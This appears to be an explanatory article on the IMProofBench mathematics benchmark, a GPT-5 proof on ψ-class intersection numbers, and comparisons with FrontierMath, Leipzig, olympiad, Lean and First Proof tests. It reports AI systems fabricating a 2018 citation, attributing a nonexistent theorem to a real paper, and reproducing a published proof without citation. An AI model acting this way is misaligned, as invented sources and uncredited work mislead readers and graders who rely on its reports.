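GPT-5's proof varies the exponents at two marked points at a time, keeping their sum q and all the other exponents fixed. Sₜ is the intersection number when the first point has exponent t and the second has q − t.

The simplest interesting example is a curve of genus 2 with only two marked points, where q = d = 5:

| t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
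| Sₜ × 5760 | 5 | 15 | 29 | 29 | 15 | 5 |

The row is the same read forwards or backwards. This symmetry, Sₜ = S_(q−t), holds in general because swapping the labels of the two points does not change the intersection number.

The next step is the main idea. The ψ-classes are nef, which is a form of positivity in algebraic geometry, and a general theorem about nef classes, the Khovanskii–Teissier inequality, then implies that

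Sₜ² ≥ Sₜ₋₁ · Sₜ₊₁.

A sequence with this property is called log-concave. In the example, the entry at t = 1 satisfies it because 15² = 225 is larger than 5 × 29 = 145.

Log-concavity means that the ratio of each entry to the previous one never increases along the sequence. In the example, the ratios are 3, 1.93, 1, 0.52 and 0.33. By symmetry, each ratio in the first half is the inverse of one in the second half, as with 3 and 0.33. Since the ratios never increase, each one in the first half is at least as large as its inverse, and a positive number with that property is at least 1. The sequence therefore cannot fall before the middle or, by symmetry, rise after it.

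Therefore, whenever one exponent exceeds another by 2 or more, moving one unit from the larger to the smaller never reduces the intersection number. In the example, the table entry rises from 5 to 15 to 29 as the exponents go from (5, 0) to (4, 1) to (3, 2). From any starting point, repeating this move eventually balances the exponents without reducing the intersection number, so some balanced choice must give the maximum.

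GPT-5's proof includes the claim that the process ends but no reason for it. This gap is small and easy to fill. An alternative proof in the same paper shows that every move reduces the sum of the squared exponents, which cannot keep falling forever because it is a positive whole number. In the example, the sum falls from 25 to 17 to 13.

GPT-5's answer also contained a real mistake, though not in the proof itself. An accompanying remark gave the wrong formula for genus 0, which yields 2/5 instead of 1 for the exponents (3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Claude helped find the error while Schmitt was preparing the paper.

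Part of the argument has a computer-checked proof in Lean. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote it in about a day with advice from GPT-5.2 and little guidance from Schmitt, who had never used Lean. The Lean proof shows that any positive function with the required symmetry and log-concavity takes its largest value on balanced exponents. Schmitt proved in ordinary prose that the intersection numbers have these properties because, to Schmitt's knowledge, the necessary algebraic geometry was not yet available in Lean.

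#### Failed attempts and the value of the result

Other attempts on the same problem failed in ways that graders had seen elsewhere in the benchmark. Several models proved only the case of genus 0 or offered vague suggestions for higher genus. Some presented false counterexamples. Others checked small cases by computer, which supports a conjecture but does not prove it.

At least one model cited a 2018 paper, "A proof of the concavity conjecture for intersection numbers of ψ-classes", that does not exist. The citation included an author, journal, volume and page numbers, but the real journal has other work on most of those pages. The invented title fit the problem, since log-concavity is the key to GPT-5's proof, so a reader could have caught the fabrication only by looking up the reference.

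In repeated runs, the OpenAI models o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro arrived at the same successful strategy. The newer GPT-5.1 failed in its only run. It might have solved the problem on another attempt, which is why a single attempt per problem is a noisy measure of ability.

Schmitt calls the theorem "a neat little result" but considers it borderline for publication. The proof was unexpectedly simple, using a few basic properties of ψ-classes and none of the deeper theory of intersection numbers. The question had probably remained open because it was new and researchers in the field seldom ask which intersection numbers are largest. GPT-5 produced new mathematics, but its success is not evidence that it could solve problems specialists had already spent years on.

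## How it compares with FrontierMath, olympiad tests and later research tests

Mathematics benchmarks differ mainly in how hard their problems are and in what a model has to produce. Some require only an answer, some a proof that people read, and some a Lean proof that a computer checks. The table compares IMProofBench with the most similar benchmarks and gives a recent top score for each.

| Test | Level | What is checked, and by whom | Size | Secrecy | Top score |
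|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMProofBench, second version | PhD level and research | Whole proof, by a mathematician | 77 | Private | 49%, GPT-5.4 (July 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research | Final answer, by a program | 43 | Private except for 2 problems | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| Benchmarks in Leipzig | Research | Final answer, by AI judges with an answer key | 100 | Public | 91%, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro (September 2026) |
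| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | School competition | Whole proof, by people | 6 | Public after the contest | 35 of 42 points, an OpenAI model (July 2025) |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Open problems | Lean proof, by a program | 68 | Public | 3%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| First Proof, third batch | Research, solved but unpublished | Whole proof, by expert referees | 10 | Private until the results | 9 of 10, ProofCouncil (October 2026) |

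The models behind these scores are up to 14 months apart in age, so the scores do not show which test is hardest.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is the best-known final-answer benchmark for advanced mathematics. The research organisation Epoch AI runs it and sorts its 338 problems into four tiers by difficulty. Tiers 1–3 contain 295 problems, ranging from undergraduate mathematics to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 contains 43 research-level problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

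In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the model can reason and run Python until it submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. The model is also asked to explain its reasoning, but the explanation does not affect the score.

Schmitt and colleagues object that a model can take a shortcut to the right answer without solving the whole problem. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a possible example. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. But mathematicians also build on existing theorems, and IMProofBench gives its models web search so that they can do the same. The objection is stronger against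 a model that guesses a pattern from a few small cases and never proves it.

Their other criticism concerns OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath and has privileged access to it. Before a revision in June 2026, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, along with 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the rest and compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the two groups:

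| | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, the left column should be higher in both rows. It is much lower in Tier 4, though Epoch AI considers neither row's difference statistically significant. The comparison for Tiers 1–3 is weaker because OpenAI had the withheld problems and lacked only their solutions.

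Anthropic's result is more reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists revised Tier 4 scores of 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic doesn't have OpenAI's exclusive access, so a model can evidently score very high without it.

Errors in the problems mattered more than either criticism. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath. After people checked the problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350. Schmitt's white paper had put the usual error rate in machine-learning benchmarks at 5 to 10%.

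The revision changed or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. If all 19 had wrong stored answers, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the old version. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on that version therefore understates its ability by an unknown amount. On the corrected version, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, so Tier 4 is saturated.

### Benchmarks in Leipzig

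Automatic checking makes a test easy to repeat, and a project from spring 2026 shows how much repetition can reveal. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) collected 100 final-answer questions from 49 mathematicians, mostly during a three-day workshop at a Max Planck Institute in Leipzig. They accepted a question only if at most three of five leading models answered it correctly. IMProofBench has no such rule, which partly explains why Leipzig's first scores were lower.

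| Date (2026) | Models | Attempts per question | Solved by the best model | Still unsolved by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 22 May | 3 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 2 June | 2 | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| 28 September | 9 | 1 | 91 | 1 |

GPT-5.5 was the best model in each of the first two rounds. It solved 44 questions with one attempt each, and with 20 attempts it solved 75 at least once. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Claude Opus 4.7's total depended heavily on repeated attempts. Only 15% of its attempts were correct, yet it solved 44 questions at least once, including 19 that it got right in at most three of the 20 attempts.

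Extra attempts are less useful to someone who does not already know the answer, because that person still has to identify the correct one. They also do not explain the whole fall in unsolved questions, since the later rounds used stronger models, some of which could search the web and run code.

In IMProofBench, adding a code interpreter cancelled GPT-5's gain from web search. Stump and colleagues saw something similar in spring 2026, when models with computing tools resorted to brute force, ran out of time and did worse than they had without the tools. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with a code interpreter and 68 without one, although without it the model also used up its token budget on repeated web searches. Code may have hurt the earlier results because of a weakness in those models.

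The organisers also used the models' answers to check their own. During the repeated runs, authors corrected four of their answers, and three of the corrections matched GPT-5.5 Pro's answers. Stump and colleagues conclude that exercise-style questions drawn from published research no longer challenge the best models. The questions are now public, so the training data for future models may also include them.

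### Olympiad proofs

Before IMProofBench, people who graded AI-written proofs mostly used problems from school competitions. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) each set six problems that need ingenuity but little specialist knowledge, and human graders mark the full solutions.

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had people grade models' answers to the 2025 USAMO soon after the contest, and most models scored under 5%. Within months the best scores on that contest had passed 60%. MathArena, a project by some of the same researchers, tests models on new competitions before the problems can enter the models' training data. In July 2025 a general-purpose OpenAI model earned 35 of 42 points on that year's IMO, a gold-medal result that OpenAI mentions in its *First Proof submissions*.

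This rapid progress supports Schmitt and colleagues' case for moving on to research problems, but olympiad proofs are easier to grade. Olympiad problems come with official solutions and many people can judge the answers, whereas a question about moduli spaces may have only a handful of competent judges.

Two other tests have similar names. IMO-ProofBench, by Luong and colleagues, covers olympiad-level proofs and uses an AI judge. ProofBench, by Bowler and Carmesin, is a planned set of research-level problems in Lean.

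### Proofs that a computer can check

IMProofBench does not require proofs in Lean, even though human grading is slow. In 2025, Schmitt explained that Lean had limited coverage of current research and that models lacked practice with it. The July 2026 version of the paper repeats part of this argument, stating that models usually need special training to write formal proofs and do poorly without it.

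Epoch AI at first agreed that Lean was not ready, so it wrote an ordinary checking program for each problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved research questions separate from the tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announced the 14-problem pilot, explains that Lean lacked the foundations of many fields, that a solution might need concepts nobody had yet formalised, and that models might exploit bugs in Lean.

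Using a program to check answers works well when the solution is a concrete object. One of the 14 problems asks for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a group of symmetries called M₂₃. Nobody knows how to find such a polynomial, but a computer can quickly test a candidate. The method rules out problems whose solution is a new theory or a general argument, so it covers only part of research mathematics.

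GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of these problems, a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and failed to prove in several attempts. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could also solve it at least some of the time. Those are the three models with headline scores in the second version of IMProofBench.

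By September 2026 Epoch AI was using Lean after all. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems from the many hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their significance and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean with a budget of $300.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 in computing. These scores are hard to compare with those on IMProofBench, because a model that finds a proof can still fail if it can't translate the proof into Lean in time. The translation can be far longer than the original proof. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in 18 pages of prose, but the Lean version took 1.2 million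 lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not contain.

Even so, the objections from 2025 are much weaker now. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had solved ten open problems with proofs that Lean accepted. Missing foundations now make a formal proof longer but not impossible, and current models write Lean far better than the ones Schmitt had in mind.

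A better reason to keep human graders is that Lean can check a formal proof, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original question. Lean also doesn't assess whether a proof is readable, contains a new idea or credits the work it uses.

### First Proof and ProofCouncil

First Proof assesses those qualities, among others. Mathematicians contribute problems they have solved in their research but not yet published, and the organisers release everything after grading, including the AI's proofs and the referees' reports. Each batch can therefore be an unseen test only once, whereas IMProofBench keeps its problems private so that it can reuse them.

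A first batch in February 2026 had few rules, and OpenAI had people choose the best of several attempts on some problems. For the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran every system themselves, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. The people who wrote the problems had earlier tried them on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 for up to 30 minutes, and none of these models had solved any of the ten, so the set is harder for AI than an unfiltered sample of research problems would be.

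Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system wrote it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee trusted any specialist to fix it and would not need to see the correction. IMProofBench's form has no such rule for choosing between a 2 and a 3.

Grading this carefully is slow. Thirty referees met for two days to assess 39 solutions. At that pace, they would have needed about 180 days to assess the roughly 3,500 answers that models produced in the second Leipzig round. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that a main finding was how hard the solutions were to check.

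The IMProofBench team entered ProofCouncil, a harness in which several models propose, criticise and improve proofs. The June version relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, with input from Google's and Anthropic's models. To tune ProofCouncil, the team asked mathematicians for practice problems and received 30 within days. The October version used GPT-6 Astra and its Pro variant, again with input from Google's and Anthropic's models.

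| Batch | System | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (June 2026) | ProofCouncil | 6 of 10 | $3,186 |
| Second (June 2026) | UCLA's harness | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| Second (June 2026) | GPT-5.5 Pro alone | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Second (June 2026) | Princeton's harness | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |
| Third (October 2026) | ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| Third (October 2026) | GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 of 10 | $36 |
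| Third (October 2026) | Harness around Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 of 10 | about $2,000 |

These results come from tests with different problems, graders and rules from IMProofBench's, and ProofCouncil combines several models rather than using a single one, so its 9 of 10 does not mean that AI solves 90% of IMProofBench.

Published accounts disagree about how many problems ProofCouncil solved in June. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports six, which matches the editors' verdicts. But First Proof (2026) announced in October that ProofCouncil had solved two more problems than in the previous batch, which implies that it solved seven in June. The most likely explanation is problem 6, for which ProofCouncil produced nothing because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. GPT-5.5 Pro alone solved that problem, and Abouzaid and colleagues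 thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have too. Scientific American reported "six or seven" and attributed the uncertainty to borderline verdicts.

ProofCouncil's best work in June was on problem 5, about an equation driven by random noise. It found a new argument with a stronger intermediate result than the human solution, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. No system solved problem 4. GPT-5.5 Pro's attempted proof cited a theorem almost identical to the claim and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such statement. IMProofBench graders had seen the same fault.

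Several correct solutions would still have been unacceptable in a journal. On problem 2, ProofCouncil followed a published paper by the problem's author almost line by line, even reusing its labels, without citing it. By October, referees judged the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions and four of GPT-6 Astra's. Exposition was still poor, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for it.

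The October batch also penalised wrong answers more than missing ones, which gave systems an incentive to admit failure that IMProofBench lacks. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) shows that Anthropic's harness, Siege, left some problems unanswered.

ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra but cost 52 times as much, or about $926 for each extra solution. Part of its advantage may come from the stronger Pro variant rather than from the harness. With only ten problems, a gap of two could also be chance. So could GPT-6 Astra's gain of two over GPT-5.5 Pro, which was tested on a different set of problems.

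### Beyond the benchmarks

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found with GPT-6 Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best bound had been 246 for more than a decade until Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. AI proofs of far more famous conjectures followed in October and November, so IMProofBench's July scores now understate by a wide margin what the strongest systems can do.
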